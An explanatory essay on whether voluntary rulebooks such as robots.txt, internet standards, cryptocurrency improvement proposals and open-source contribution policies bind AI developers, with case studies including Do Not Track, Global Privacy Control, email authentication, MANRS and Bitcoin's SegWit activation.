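# Voluntary rulebooks in permissionless communities and whether they bind AI developers

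## What is a voluntary rulebook, and what would it mean for one to bind?

A voluntary rulebook is a written set of norms that a community publishes without legal power to impose them. Many of the best-known examples come from permissionless communities, which are groups or networks that anyone can join, build on or copy without approval, so no owner can expel a rule-breaker from the whole community. On the internet, for example, anyone can connect a server, and a network that refuses traffic from a badly run server cannot stop other networks from accepting it. Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin also work this way, as does open-source software, whose code anyone may copy and develop separately. However, a single website or software project within such a community usually has an owner who can shut people out of it.

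AI developers, the companies and groups that train AI models or build products on them, now regularly encounter such rules. The most familiar is robots.txt, a file on a website that lists which automated visitors may fetch which pages.

### Four kinds of rulebook

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers, publishes its standards as numbered documents called Requests for Comments (RFCs). Participants draft them in public and approve them by rough consensus, and nobody has to implement them.

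An improvement proposal is a public document that proposes a change to a shared system, usually a cryptocurrency network such as Bitcoin or Ethereum. Anyone may write one, and volunteer editors check its form and give it a number. The change takes effect only if enough people run software that includes it.

Codes of conduct govern how a project's participants treat one another and set out a procedure for complaints. Project leaders often adopt a ready-made text. *From Collaboration to Regulation* (2026) examines three open-source projects for building AI models, PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, and reports that all three adopted the same text, the Contributor Covenant.

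Contribution policies set the terms on which outsiders may submit changes to a project. The maintainers, who decide which changes enter the code, write and amend these policies. Many projects have added rules on AI. According to *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026), these include bans, disclosure requirements and rules that hold a human accountable.

### Compliance is not the same as being bound

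A rule binds a party when the party gives up something it wanted, and could have had, because of the rule. Suppose a site asks crawlers, programs that fetch web pages in bulk, to keep away, and a company's crawler stays off it. The request did not bind the company if the company had no use for the pages, could not get past the site's password, or dropped the site because its budget ran out.

The same problem divided scholars of treaties, which resemble voluntary rulebooks because no world government enforces them. In the early 1990s Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and others reported that states mostly keep their treaties, with little threat of punishment. They argued that states usually fall short because of vague wording, a lack of means or upheavals that nobody controls, so help and openness work better than sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance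 good news about cooperation?*, found this evidence interesting but thought it unsafe to draw that conclusion from it.

Their analogy is a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in a district that made cuts and fifteen in a district that did not, counts few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals do not matter. But the orchestras with less practice may have switched to easier pieces, which she cannot learn by counting mistakes. States likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

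Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep an agreement is, by which they mean how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe the world without the treaty, so they estimate it from the position when states signed, or from the trend in the years before. On that measure a good deal of compliance looks cheap. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union cut the number of launchers and still left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Under the Montreal Protocol, the agreement to protect the ozone layer, most of the early cuts in emissions came before ratification. (States later tightened the protocol considerably, so a shallow agreement can be a useful first step.)

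The argument has limits, and Downs and colleagues concede most of them. Their estimates of depth are crude, some deep agreements hold without enforcement, and changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for compliance than sanctions and dispute resolution combined. Still, a high compliance rate for an easy rule is poor evidence that a hard one will be followed.

A related difficulty is separating a rule's effect from the reasons for adopting it. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) argues that states may comply because a commitment compels them, or because of the conditions that led them to make it. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) replies that both can be true of the same treaty. Even so, comparing adopters with non-adopters may make a rule seem responsible for good behaviour that came before it.

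Research on AI companies has the same problem. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight pledges that the US government had secured from them in 2023 and 2024. The average was 53 percent, with OpenAI at 83 and Apple at 13. A company earned a point only when its own public documents sufficiently showed it doing what a pledge described. A company that guarded its models well but didn't document this publicly would therefore lose points, while one that had always planned to test its products would earn points for documenting the tests. The scores measure documented compliance, but they don't show which companies changed their behavior. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish reports that make this clear.

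### Coordination rules and restraint rules

A coordination rule, such as a shared message format or which side of the road to drive on, needs no enforcement because anyone who breaks it while others follow it is worse off. A restraint rule requires a party to give up something that would benefit it, such as catching more fish than its quota.

Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, drew a similar line for international agreements. He argued that coordination agreements enforce themselves, while collaboration agreements need some way to detect cheating and secure compliance. An agreement enforces itself only if breaking it harms the violator immediately, and the harm comes from the breach itself rather than from how others respond. Driving on the wrong side of the road meets this test because the driver immediately risks a crash. Overfishing does not, because a fleet that exceeds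 its quota has more fish to sell and is penalized only if somebody notices and acts.

One document can contain both kinds of rule. The robots.txt standard sets a file format, which suits everyone who reads such files, and also asks crawlers to stay off the listed pages, which may not suit their operators.

### When does it pay to comply?

A party that weighs costs and benefits will follow a rule when

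F + p × L > G

where F is the benefit of following the rule, p is the chance of being caught breaking it, L is the loss if caught, and G is the gain from ignoring it. The examples below are invented and their numbers are illustrative only.

Suppose a small company sells an AI agent that has to exchange messages with other firms' agents, and an open community has published a common format. Each firm that uses the format is worth $10 to the company, 900 firms use it, and converting the company's software costs $1,000. Following the rule yields $8,000, while a private format with some extra features would yield $3,000. Nobody polices the format, so p is zero, but the company adopts it anyway. If only 200 firms used it, following the rule would yield $1,000 and the company would keep its private format. The two options yield the same amount at 400 firms, which is why a coordination rule can go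 little used for years and then spread quickly.

Suppose a company wants to train a model on the pages of a website that has asked crawlers not to take them. The pages are worth $5,000 to the company, and respecting the request earns goodwill worth $500. If the company ignores the request, there is a 10 percent chance that someone finds out, and the bad publicity would cost $8,000. The left side of the condition comes to $500 + $800 = $1,300, which is less than $5,000, so the company takes the pages. Publicity alone would change its decision only if the chance of exposure rose above 56 percent.

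The example changes if there is a gatekeeper, meaning a party that can refuse access. Here the gatekeeper is a network operator that carries traffic for thousands of websites and blocks any crawler it catches from all of them. The operator sees far more traffic than one site does, so the chance of being caught rises to 60 percent, and losing access to the other sites would cost the company $20,000. The left side is now $12,500, so the company leaves the pages alone.

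| Case | F | p × L | G | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common format, 900 users | $8,000 | $0 | $3,000 | Follows |
| Common format, 200 users | $1,000 | $0 | $3,000 | Ignores |
| Website's request, no gatekeeper | $500 | $800 | $5,000 | Ignores |
| Website's request, with gatekeeper | $500 | $12,000 | $5,000 | Follows |

A rule binds only in the last row. There, the company wanted the pages, had a fair chance of getting away with taking them, and chose not to. A perfect block would be different because it would leave the company no choice.

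The calculation does not include the harm to the website. Downs and colleagues make the same point about treaties, arguing that a punishment works if the violator loses at least as much from it as it gained from the violation, whatever the damage to the victim. In their model of two countries with 100 percent tariffs, the required punishment grows quickly as the cuts deepen. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent.

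Real parties do not always calculate, so habit and a sense of duty belong in F. But the condition explains nothing if an observer chooses the value of F afterwards to fit the behaviour.

### How a voluntary rule can come to bind

Six things can give a voluntary rule force: self-interest, reputation, software defaults, gatekeepers, contract or licence, and law. Self-interest is enough for most coordination rules, as the first example showed. It sometimes also supports restraint, as when a crawler slows down for an overloaded server so that it can keep collecting pages from it.

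Reputation works under narrower conditions. Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, studied how ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, dealt with straying cattle. The county had made dozens of area-by-area changes to the law on who pays for the damage, but these did not affect matters such as the quality of fences. Neighbours relied on their own norms. They dealt with one another over water, fences and the volunteer fire department, expected to do so for years, and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. Gossip, backed by threats to shoot the animals, usually brought an offender into line. One rancher, whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis, did not care what his neighbours thought, and neither gossip nor a complaint to the cattlemen's association changed his behaviour.

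Anonymity weakens the mechanism further. Ostrom reports in *Beyond Markets and States*, her Nobel lecture on shared resources, that isolated, anonymous people in laboratory experiments overharvest a common stock, and that letting them talk reduces the damage. Maintainers who have worked together for a decade are in something like the ranchers' position, but an unknown crawler or a day-old account has no reputation to lose.

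Software defaults lead people to follow rules they never consider. If a popular crawling program obeys robots.txt unless its user turns that setting off, most users will comply without deciding to. A company that badly wants the pages will change the setting, so defaults work best when complying means giving up little.

Oil tankers are the clearest example of enforcement by gatekeepers. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges were three to thirty times the limit. States then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet owners installed them almost without exception. Ports could turn away or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and one day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Downs and colleagues attribute the compliance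 to that threat and to better monitoring. Equipment is also much easier to inspect than a discharge in mid-ocean, so the new rule raised p as well as L.

A contract or licence gives permission on conditions, and a party that breaks them may lose the permission or face a claim in court. This helps only where the party needs the permission and the owner can afford to sue. A legislature, regulator or court can go further and turn a voluntary text into a legal duty, but that does not guarantee compliance. Ellickson argued that the county's ordinances were ineffective because legal rules are costly to learn and enforce.

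### Which party does the rule bind?

Several parties can be involved in a single act by an AI system. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits code and runs commands with little human direction, to fix a bug in a project that bans AI-written code. The programmer may have ticked a box accepting the policy, but the company that built the agent may have promised the project nothing, and the agent may never have opened the file that contains the policy. If the maintainers ban the programmer's account, the company loses almost nothing.

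The compliance condition suits companies and contributors, who have money and reputations at stake. An agent's conduct depends mostly on its training and instructions, so penalties influence it through the people who provide them. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents and found that they largely obeyed rules to disclose AI use or verify their work once they were shown the rules, but that none refused banned work on its own. These results divide in much the same way as the treaty debate. Better communication was enough for rules that added a step, but the paper concludes that bans need enforcement outside the agent.

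As *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* notes, developers may also emphasize, conceal or blur the role of AI according to what they think a project wants, which lowers the chance of being caught. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, propose three tiers of policy for open-source projects. At the lowest tier, enforcement is only the maintainers' discretion to close low-value AI submissions. A maintainer who uses that power can judge the submission without first deciding whether the company, the agent or the contributor was at fault.

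## Which internet standards were followed, and which were ignored?

Internet standards have the longest record of the four kinds of rulebook. The IETF dates from 1986, and some of its standards have reached nearly every computer while others went almost unused. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) sets standards for the web, and its best-known failure is also one of the clearest tests of a voluntary restraint rule.

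### How the IETF writes a standard

Anyone may join an IETF working group, read its mailing list and object to a draft. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) traces how these groups make decisions to a 1992 talk by the engineer Dave Clark, who rejected "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code". Voting would also be difficult because the IETF has participants but no members, so nobody can say who would be entitled to vote. At meetings, a working group's chair may ask people to hum for or against an idea to gauge support without a count.

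The chair then has to judge whether the group has answered each technical objection. In one of Resnick's examples, an engineer argues that protocol Y is cleaner than protocol X. The group replies that it already has a lot of code resembling X, and that an untested design might not work with existing systems. If the chair finds that the group weighed the objection honestly, the chair can declare rough consensus even though the engineer still disagrees. The engineer can appeal. A proposal with a hundred supporters and five objectors may still lack rough consensus if nobody has answered the five. Resnick also rules out deals in which two people drop their objections to each other's proposals, because that leaves two problems unsolved.

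This process is good at finding technical faults. It is a weaker test of whether companies will pay to deploy the result, because a company that dislikes a standard can stay away and not use it.

*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines a fixed vocabulary that many standards use. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD allows exceptions for good reasons, provided the implementer has understood and weighed the consequences. MAY marks a free choice. Bradner told writers to use such words sparingly and to reserve MUST for what systems need in order to work together or to prevent harm.

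The word MUST in an internet standard has less force than its capital letters suggest. Alvestrand (2004) explained in *A Mission Statement for the IETF* that a standard describes how to do something for those who want to do it, and that publishing one is not an attempt to mandate or police its use. A MUST therefore applies to people who say they are following the standard, and a company that has never said so breaks no promise by ignoring it. The same is true of RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard. Grover et al. (2021), in *Establishing the Protocol Police*, invented an enforcement body as an April Fools' joke and told readers to send complaints to /dev/null, which discards everything it receives.

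### What makes a standard spread

In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, Thaler and Aboba (2008) used eight case studies to work out why some protocols succeed. They counted a protocol as successful if it met its original goals and became widely used, and they advised waiting five to ten years before calling one a failure.

Two factors mattered most in whether a protocol was adopted. It had to meet a real need, ideally with a clear gain for every organisation that had to change something, and it had to benefit early adopters even if the rest of the internet did not change. Network address translation, which lets several devices share one internet address, met both conditions. An office short of addresses could solve its problem by installing it, without asking anyone.

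Multicast between networks allows a sender to transmit a single copy of a video stream, which routers then duplicate for many viewers. Every router along the path had to support it. Applications got most of the benefit, while network operators had to do much of the work, and those that charged customers by bandwidth stood to lose income. The industry mostly chose to send separate copies instead.

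At first, the quality of a standard's design had surprisingly little effect on whether it was adopted. IPX, a rival of the internet protocol IPv4, was arguably better designed, but IPv4 came with freely available code funded by a US defence research agency. WEP, an early form of Wi-Fi encryption, spread despite serious flaws because users had no alternative. WAP, a system for browsing on early mobile phones, carried royalties on two patents and a $27,000 fee to help maintain it, and it failed against more open competitors.

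In terms of the compliance condition, the successful protocols gave each adopter a benefit, F, larger than G, the gain from doing something else, so no one had to catch or punish anybody. Thaler and Aboba mention that governments can change these payoffs, as Japan did with economic incentives for IPv6. But their cases are mostly tools that people wanted, which makes them a poor guide to whether companies will follow rules that reduce their revenue, and multicast, the closest case, failed.

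### Do Not Track

Do Not Track (DNT) was a request of that kind. Advertising companies follow people from site to site, often using cookies, which are small files stored in the browser, and use the record to choose which ads to show them. A person who wanted this to stop could tick a box in their browser, which then added the line "DNT: 1" to each request it sent to a website.

The W3C had already tried a more elaborate scheme, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, which it recommended as a standard in 2002. Websites described their privacy practices in a format that browsers could compare with a user's wishes. *Privacy Preference Signals* (Hils, Woods and Böhme, 2021) reports that nearly 20,000 sites in a 2010 sample had adopted it. Privacy advocates objected that a site faced no consequences for misstating its practices. Microsoft, the only browser maker to adopt the scheme fully, dropped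 it in 2016.

Do Not Track (DNT) was simpler, and browser makers took it up quickly. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web-tracking research, dates the proposal to 2009. According to LWN, a news site for programmers, Microsoft added it to Internet Explorer in March 2011, Apple to Safari a month later and Google to Chrome in November 2012. The W3C set up a working group in September 2011.

Many people turned on Do Not Track. Hils and colleagues cite 2011 figures from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, showing that 17 percent of the browser's American users and 11 percent of its users elsewhere had done so, though Firefox users probably care about privacy more than most people. In a sample covering all browsers, which the advertising network Chitika provided for the Future of Privacy Forum's *Tracking Do Not Track*, just over 8 percent of users sent the signal.

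The companies receiving the Do Not Track (DNT) signal mostly did nothing. Hils and colleagues count nine companies that publicly declared support. Hunton's *Stanford University Study Finds Online Tracking May Continue Even After Opt Out* reports that researchers looked at 75 members of the Network Advertising Initiative, a self-regulatory body for the advertising industry, and found at least two taking steps to respect DNT. When the researchers tried the industry's own opt-out system, more than half of the sites they tested left tracking cookies in place.

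Few companies complied with DNT because an advertising company that honoured it lost the ability to target roughly one user in twelve, by Chitika's figure, while one that ignored it lost nothing. Companies also risked little damage to their reputations, because no browser showed its users whether a site respected the signal, although the standard included a way for sites to reply. So G was substantial, F was small and p was close to zero.

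Browser makers could also make the rule much more expensive to obey by turning DNT on by default. When Microsoft announced that it would do this, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, the main industry association, left the working group. As the advertisers wanted, the final specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), states that a browser MUST leave the preference unset until the user makes a choice.

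Their text contains many other MUSTs for browsers. For the companies doing the tracking, it sets rules on how to report their conduct but no rule on what that conduct should be, which Fielding and Singer left to a companion document. They also warned that expressing a preference does not mean that every recipient will comply. (The IETF's current work on a way for websites to state preferences about AI has to deal with the same gap.)

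The W3C closed its Do Not Track working group on 17 January 2019. Jia (2019), announcing the decision for the consortium, cited a lack of adoption. Mozilla removed the Do Not Track checkbox from Firefox in version 135. Silicon UK's *Mozilla Drops ‘Do Not Track’ For Upcoming Firefox Browser* quotes the company's explanation that many sites did not respect the signal and that it could sometimes reduce privacy. A German court did rule against LinkedIn over the signal, but only for telling users that it had no legal effect. According to heise online's *Is too rarely respected*, the court did not order the company to obey it.

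A few companies seem to have been exceptions and honoured Do Not Track. Chitika did so while delivering more than four billion targeted advertisements a month, so it presumably gave up some income. Digital Trends' *Your ‘Do Not Track’ tool might be helping websites track you* also names Reddit, Pinterest and Medium. Nobody has shown how much honouring it cost any of them.

### Global Privacy Control

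Global Privacy Control (GPC) uses almost the same technique, with the browser adding the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request. The draft came out in October 2020, and its main novelty was legal. The line is an instruction not to sell the user's personal data, which is close to the wording of the California Consumer Privacy Act. That act took effect in January 2020 and gives California residents a right to opt out of such sales.

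Global Privacy Control (GPC) at first did no better than Do Not Track (DNT). In February 2021, Hils and colleagues found that Brave was the only browser with GPC built in and that fewer than ten websites had adopted it. According to *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025), California's attorney general confirmed during 2021 that businesses must treat the signal as a valid opt-out. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case over ignoring it, and according to *SoK*, that settlement established that a business which disregards GPC breaks the law. Disney later paid $2.75 million, then the largest settlement under the California Consumer Privacy Act, according to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*.

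*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of Colorado and Connecticut have also brought Global Privacy Control cases, and that California will require every browser to include the signal from 2027. It attributes the failure of both Do Not Track and its predecessor to a lack of enforcement.

Compliance rose after the Sephora case. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) followed the 25,000 most popular websites for a year. In November 2022, 212 of the sites that had an opt-out link on their homepage also respected GPC. A year later, 814 sites respected it. The second count was not limited to sites with such a link, so the true growth was probably smaller.

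Progress then slowed. For *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) crawled 11,708 sites, looking for four kinds of machine-readable record of whether a visitor has opted out. About a third of the sites that showed signs of selling or sharing data had at least one of these records. Of those, 44 percent correctly recorded the opt-out in every such record they had in December 2023, 43 percent in February 2024 and 45 percent in April. The study could not score the other two-thirds this way.

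A correct record does not prove that the tracking stopped. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* found that switching on GPC cut persistent tracking cookies by about 30 percent on average. Advertising companies further down the chain may never check whether a visitor has opted out. *PrivAudit* (2026) cites an earlier audit of the industry's own system for passing on Californian opt-outs, in which 90 percent of advertising and analytics domains never read the opt-out. PYMNTS reports that an audit by the firm webXray also found thousands of sites ignoring GPC, but webXray sells its tool to lawyers looking for violations, so it has an interest in finding many.

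The comparison with DNT is close to a natural experiment, because the two signals are technically very similar and only GPC had a law behind it. But some of the difference in compliance may exist because GPC was cheaper to comply with, rather than because of the threat of a fine. GPC requires less of sites, which can keep their own records of visitors as long as they don't sell or share them. Many sites also already had opt-out systems, because the Act required them, so connecting the signal to those systems cost fairly little.

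The financial threat is modest. If a site faced a one-in-a-hundred chance of a settlement as large as Disney's, its expected cost would be $27,500, which a large publisher could easily earn back from advertising. That would help explain why fewer than half of the sites that Hausladen and colleagues could score complied. Sites that do comply may do so grudgingly. Since January 2026 California has required sites to confirm to visitors that they honoured the signal, and Grigsby (2026), in *GPC Opt Out*, found that many consent banners did this so confusingly that he wondered whether it was deliberate.

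Another privacy signal, written by the advertising industry, spread much faster than either of these. After the European Union enacted its data protection law, an industry body formed a working group to develop the Transparency and Consent Framework, a common format for recording what a visitor agreed to in a cookie banner. By February 2021, when GPC was on fewer than ten sites, Hils and colleagues found the framework's second version on more than 6,700 of the 100,000 most popular sites, and 684 companies had registered to receive the data. The framework gave those companies a legal basis for using personal data. Clicking "Reject all" often left in place the uses for which a company claimed a "legitimate interest". The format solved a coordination problem for the industry and required relatively little of it, so its wide adoption is weak evidence that it restrained anyone.

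### Email authentication

Email's original protocol lets a sender write any address in the "From" line, and engineers published three standards to fix this. Under SPF, published in 2006, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) lists the servers that may send its mail. DKIM, from 2007, adds a cryptographic signature to each message. DMARC, from 2015, connects those checks to the address the reader sees and lets the owner ask receivers to reject messages that fail.

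For years all three were optional, and companies had weak incentives to adopt them. Adoption protected a company's own name from impostors, but much of the benefit went to the people who would otherwise have received the fraudulent mail. *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (Durumeric et al., 2015) found a DMARC policy on only 1.1 percent of more than 700,000 mail servers, though DMARC was new that year. By 2023, 27.2 percent of 1.8 million leading domains had adopted it, according to EasyDMARC, which sells tools for it.

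In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that they would make these standards a condition of delivery. From February 2024 anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts had to use SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC policy. Google first delayed a small share of the mail that broke the rules, then began rejecting some of it in April. Microsoft announced similar requirements for Outlook.com in 2025.

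Google reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65 percent in 2024, or 265 billion messages. EasyDMARC put DMARC adoption at 47.7 percent in 2025. Adoption was already rising before Google and Yahoo's mandate, so the mandate did not cause all of the increase, but the 65 percent fall within a year is hard to explain any other way.

The change was also smaller than the adoption figures suggest, because most senders did only what they needed to get their mail delivered. Google accepts a DMARC policy of "none", under which the sender requests no action against forged mail. In EasyDMARC's 2025 data, only 7.7 percent of the leading domains had the strictest policy.

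### MANRS

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, which announce to one another the addresses they can reach. By default, networks accept most of these announcements without checking them, so a false one, whether a mistake or an attack, can send traffic to the wrong place. In 2014 the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, and a group of network operators launched a pledge called Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS). Members promise to filter out false announcements by their customers, publish accurate information about their own routes and keep their contact details current. They are also encouraged to block traffic with a forged source address.

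Much of the benefit of complying goes to other networks. The main sanction is losing membership, which matters only to an operator whose customers have heard of the programme.

*Mind Your MANRS* (Du et al., 2022) used public routing data to compare MANRS members with other networks. Members were more likely to follow the practices in the pledge, although some fell short of its requirements. This is better evidence than a count of signatures, but operators that already took security seriously had more reason to join, so the pledge may not have caused the difference. Von Stein raised the same problem about treaties.

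The result for forged addresses is less encouraging. *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie et al., 2019) reports tests in which volunteers' computers tried to send packets with false source addresses. At least a quarter of the tested networks let such packets out, and MANRS members were no more likely to block them than other networks. Blocking forged packets mainly protects people on other networks, who can't easily see which network failed to block them.

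### What separates the cases

| Rule | Cost of complying | Who enforces it | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track | Advertising income | Nobody | Nine companies declared support |
| Global Privacy Control | Income from selling or sharing data | State attorneys general | 45% of sites with opt-out records, April 2024 |
| Email authentication | Setting up and maintaining records | Mailbox providers | Unauthenticated mail to Gmail down 65% in 2024 |
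| MANRS | Filtering that mostly helps others | The programme, by removing members | Members follow more of the practices, but are no better at blocking forged addresses |

The mailbox providers got the quickest response, and the compliance condition suggests why. Google's computers check every message, so a bulk sender that breaks the rule is almost certain to be caught and penalized immediately. A state attorney general has to notice a website, investigate it and negotiate a settlement, which may take years. Sephora's $1.2 million settlement looks like a much heavier penalty than a rejected email, but few companies expect to face one.

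How much companies must give up to comply also matters. Google and Yahoo asked for some technical work from senders who badly wanted their mail to arrive. No gatekeeper in these cases tried to make companies give up a major source of income, so the email result doesn't show that enforcement would work in that situation. DNT had no enforcement and would have required companies to give up a lot, so the table can't separate the effects of these two factors.

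Four cases are also very few. They are well known partly because they clearly succeeded or failed, and they leave out the many standards that companies quietly follow or neglect. A random sample of RFCs might show more restraint without enforcement than these examples suggest, or many mandates that achieved nothing.

At least one famous mandate achieved very little. In 1990 the US government began requiring its agencies to buy equipment that used OSI, an officially backed set of networking protocols that competed with the internet's own. It dropped the requirement in 1995, when the internet protocols were already dominant.

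Supporters of voluntary standards see this as the typical case. They argue that IETF standards spread because nobody has to adopt them. Engineers can try, change or abandon a design without permission, and companies will share their work in a forum that cannot force the outcome on them. Thaler and Aboba's evidence supports much of this argument. IPv4 beat IPX because it was open, fees and patents hurt WAP, and the web's core protocols first succeeded outside the IETF. The Interactive Advertising Bureau's exit from the DNT group suggests that an IETF with the power to compel might have attracted fewer participants.

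This argument is strong for coordination rules but much weaker for restraint rules, where the freedom to leave is the problem. But the two later successes began as voluntary texts. When Google and Yahoo acted in 2023, DMARC had been public for eight years, its bugs were familiar and many senders already used it. California's attorney general likewise pointed to a signal that a group of volunteers had already designed. DNT also had a finished format and support in every major browser, but no regulator or gatekeeper ever took it up.

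## Who decides whether a cryptocurrency improvement proposal takes effect?

Cryptocurrency networks have a form of enforcement that the IETF lacks. Bitcoin is a shared record of payments, and thousands of computers called nodes each keep a copy. When somebody adds a new batch of payments, called a block, every node checks it and discards it if it breaks a rule in the node's software. If someone tries to spend coins they don't own, other people's nodes ignore the attempt. But nobody can tell a node's owner which software to run, so changing a rule means persuading owners to install new software.

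Specialised businesses produce most of the blocks. In Bitcoin, these businesses, called miners, run machines that race to solve a puzzle by trial and error. The winner adds the next block and collects new coins plus the fees users paid. Ethereum worked the same way until 2022, when it replaced miners with validators. Validators deposit ether, the network's currency, and can lose part of it for misconduct.

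### From document to rule

Anyone proposing a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal (BIP) first discusses the idea on a public mailing list, then submits a draft to the editors, who have little power over Bitcoin but can delay proposals. Blockspace's *Bitcoin's BIP process gets first overhaul in 9 years* describes a period when Luke Dashjr was the only editor and drafts waited months for a review. Five more editors then joined. Under the overhaul, BIP 3, editors check a proposal's formatting and not its merit. BIP 3 also cut the number of possible statuses from nine to four: Draft, Complete, Deployed and Closed (murchandamus, 2024, *Updated BIP Process*).

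The status "Complete" means little more than that the author has finished writing the proposal. BIP 110, which would limit the data that people store in Bitcoin, became Complete in June 2026, about six weeks before nearly all miners rejected it.

Ethereum Improvement Proposals (EIPs) go through Draft, Review and Last Call before they become Final. An EIP that changes the network's rules also needs the support of the teams that write Ethereum's node software, who decide in open calls which proposals go into the next upgrade. Validators and node operators then have to install the upgrade. Another class of proposals, Ethereum Requests for Comments (ERCs), sets conventions for applications. One example is ERC-8004, a scheme for registering AI agents. ERCs need no upgrade, because any programmer can follow one without permission.

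A soft fork tightens a network's rules, so that every block allowed under the new rules was also allowed under the old ones. A hard fork permits something the old rules forbade. If Bitcoin halved its maximum block size, nodes running old software would still accept the smaller blocks, so this would be a soft fork. If it doubled the maximum, old nodes would reject the larger blocks, and anyone who hadn't upgraded would end up on a separate network.

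Soft forks are therefore easier, but they still need miners' support. When two valid versions of the record compete, a node follows the one that took the most computing work to produce. If most miners enforce the tighter rules, their version grows fastest, and nodes that have not upgraded follow it too. If only a few miners do, the nodes that enforce the new rules split off onto a short separate chain.

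### Segregated Witness

Segregated Witness, or SegWit, was a soft fork that moved the signatures in a Bitcoin transaction into a separate part of the block. It fixed a flaw that let outsiders alter a transaction's identifier, and it made room for more payments. Bitcoin Core, the project that maintains the most widely used node software, released it in October 2016.

Under BIP 9, a miner shows support for a Bitcoin soft fork by setting a marker in each block. Bitcoin Core's *Version bits miners FAQ* (2016) describes the marker as a signal that the miner is ready to check the new rules, and adds that a soft fork fails if it misses its deadline. bips.dev's *Version bits with timeout and delay*, the text of BIP 9, sets the threshold at 1,916 of the 2,016 blocks in a period of about two weeks, or 95 percent. The high threshold was meant to prevent a split, but it also allowed miners who produced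 101 blocks in each period, about 5 percent of the total, to stop a change by leaving the marker out.

Miners began signalling support for SegWit in November 2016, with a deadline a year later, but for months support stayed well below half, far short of the 95 percent needed to activate it. Many of the miners who held out wanted larger blocks through a hard fork and didn't want to give up their leverage. Some developers suspected that miners also had another motive, because SegWit made the hidden version of ASICBoost, a trick that let mining machines skip part of the work, impractical. Bitmain, the largest maker of mining machines, denied using the hidden version.

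In March 2017 a developer using the name Shaolinfry proposed BIP 148. From 1 August, nodes running it would reject every block that did not signal for SegWit, whatever share of miners agreed. Only a minority of nodes installed it, but it created a risk for miners who refused to signal. If exchanges and wallets followed the same rule, those miners would be earning coins that many people would not accept. If most miners later followed it too, the refusers' blocks could disappear from the blockchain.

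In May 2017, more than 50 companies, including miners with over 80 percent of Bitcoin's computing power, signed the New York Agreement, a compromise to activate SegWit and then double the block size through a hard fork. BIP 91, by the developer James Hilliard, offered a quick way to activate SegWit. It needed signals in only 269 of 336 blocks, or 80 percent over about two days. Once it was active, the miners enforcing it rejected any block that didn't signal for SegWit. The remaining miners then had to signal or lose their income, which made it possible to reach SegWit's original 95 percent threshold.

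BIP 91 reached its threshold around 21 July, ten days before the BIP 148 deadline. SegWit took effect on 24 August 2017. Supporters of larger blocks had already left on 1 August to create Bitcoin Cash, a separate currency with a copy of Bitcoin's history. In November, the organisers of the New York Agreement called off its other half, the hard fork, for lack of consensus.

Supporters of BIP 148 say that users forced miners to accept SegWit, while others credit the companies' deal. The timing fits either account, because miners agreed to SegWit before the deadline but would have had little reason to hurry without it. Either way, miners who had withheld their signal for months gave up a bargaining position and received nothing lasting for it, so SegWit was a rule that bound some of them.

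### The DAO and the copy that survived

Ethereum's best-known hard fork reversed a theft. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. In 2016 it raised ether then worth about $150 million, around 14 percent of all ether. On 17 June an attacker began draining the fund through a bug and took about 3.6 million ether. The fund's code prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for roughly a month.

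Developers first prepared a soft fork that would freeze the money, but dropped it after researchers showed that attackers could use it to overload miners. They then proposed a hard fork to move the fund's ether into a contract from which investors could claim refunds. An informal vote weighted by holdings was about 87 percent in favour, though holders of only a small fraction of all ether took part. The fork took place on 20 July 2016, and most miners followed it.

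Some users kept running the old software, arguing that Ethereum had promised programs that nobody could override. Their network became Ethereum Classic, and an exchange began trading its coin within days. Everyone who had held ether before the fork now held the same amount on both networks, except that the attacker kept the stolen coins only on the old one. Ethereum Classic is still running ten years later, though it is worth a small fraction of Ethereum.

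Each side got the rules it wanted, and neither could impose them on the other. But the dissenters could copy only the software and the record. Most of the developers, applications and users stayed with the larger network, so the dissenters gave up much more by leaving than the phrase "anyone can copy it" suggests.

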